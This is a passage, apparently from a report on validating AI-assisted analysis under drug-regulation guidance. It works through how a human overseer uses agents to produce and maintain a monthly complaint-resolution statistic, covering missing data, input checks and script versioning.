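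The version published for consultation in July 2025 covers only models that stop learning before use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under that version, manufacturers should not use large language models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Manufacturers would also have to monitor whether new inputs still resemble the ones they tested the model on.

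On a plain reading, this would rule out an agent that writes new code to assess each batch of a medicine. It would probably allow an approved script that an agent had written earlier, because running the script doesn't involve a model. The existing rules for computerised systems would still apply to the script.

In its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in drug regulation, the US Food and Drug Administration asked companies to show that a model is credible enough for its purpose, rather than requiring identical outputs. They would need more evidence if the model strongly influences a decision or if a wrong decision would do serious harm.

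### A monthly figure from first analysis to new data format

Suppose the agency receives 1,000 complaints in March. It resolves 230 within thirty days and 570 late, and the other 200 have no closing date. The overseer does twenty fresh runs to find the share resolved within thirty days. Some runs exclude the complaints with no closing date and report 28.8%, and the rest count them as late and report 23.0%.

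The overseer traces the disagreement to the blanks and asks staff to look up a random 100 of them in the case notes. The agency had resolved 40 of the 100 on time, so the best estimate for the month is

(230 + 0.40 × 200) / 1,000 = 31.0%,

with a 95% interval of about 29.6% to 32.4%. Neither of the agents' answers is in that range, so pinning the most common one would have repeated an error every month.

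The overseer then writes the plan:

- Include every complaint filed in the month, once.
- Wait until every complaint is more than thirty days old before calculating the rate.
- Look up 100 random blanks each month and apply their on-time share to all the blanks.
- Publish the lowest and highest possible rates beside the estimate. For March, these are 23.0% if all the blanks were late and 43.0% if all were on time.
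- Report a change from the same month a year earlier only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

An agent writes a script from the plan, and the overseer tests it on invented complaints with a known rate. The script fails because it groups complaints by the month they were closed instead of the month they were filed. The agent corrects this, and the new version passes. A second model, working only from the plan and the data, writes another program that gives the same figures for three past months. The overseer approves the script as version 1.

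The script also checks its inputs and stops if a needed column is missing, if a closing date is earlier than the filing date, or if the share of blanks is outside 10% to 30%. It runs every month until the agency installs a new computer system in September.

The new system's first file has a different name for the closing-date column, so the script stops. A member of staff corrects the name and reruns the script. But the new system also writes 31 December 9999 wherever a closing date is missing, and the script would count those complaints as resolved late. If September's complaints had the same outcomes as March's, the script would report 23.0% instead of 31.0%, and the agency would seem to have got much worse.

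The check on blanks catches this because their share has fallen from 20% to zero, and the script stops before anybody publishes the figure. The date-order check misses it because 9999 comes after any filing date.

The overseer now reopens the procedure. An agent updates the script to treat the placeholder as a blank, and version 2 must pass every test that version 1 passed. The agency also exports August's complaints from both systems. Version 2 must give exactly the same result on the new file as version 1 gives on the old file, using the same sample of case notes. If it does, the overseer approves it and the series continues.

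The two results might differ because the new system defines closing differently, for example by recording a complaint as closed when staff send their first reply. In that case, changing the code is not enough. The overseer has to return to the plan, choose a definition, and either recalculate the earlier months or mark a break in the series.

Staff could also start closing complaints earlier without any change to the files, and the input checks would miss it. To detect this, each month the overseer can have staff look up a few complaints that do have closing dates. Once a year, the overseer can give the raw data and the question to a batch of current agents that can't see the script or the plan's treatment of the blanks. If they find a defensible option that the plan doesn't mention, the overseer can add it to the published alternatives or reopen the plan.
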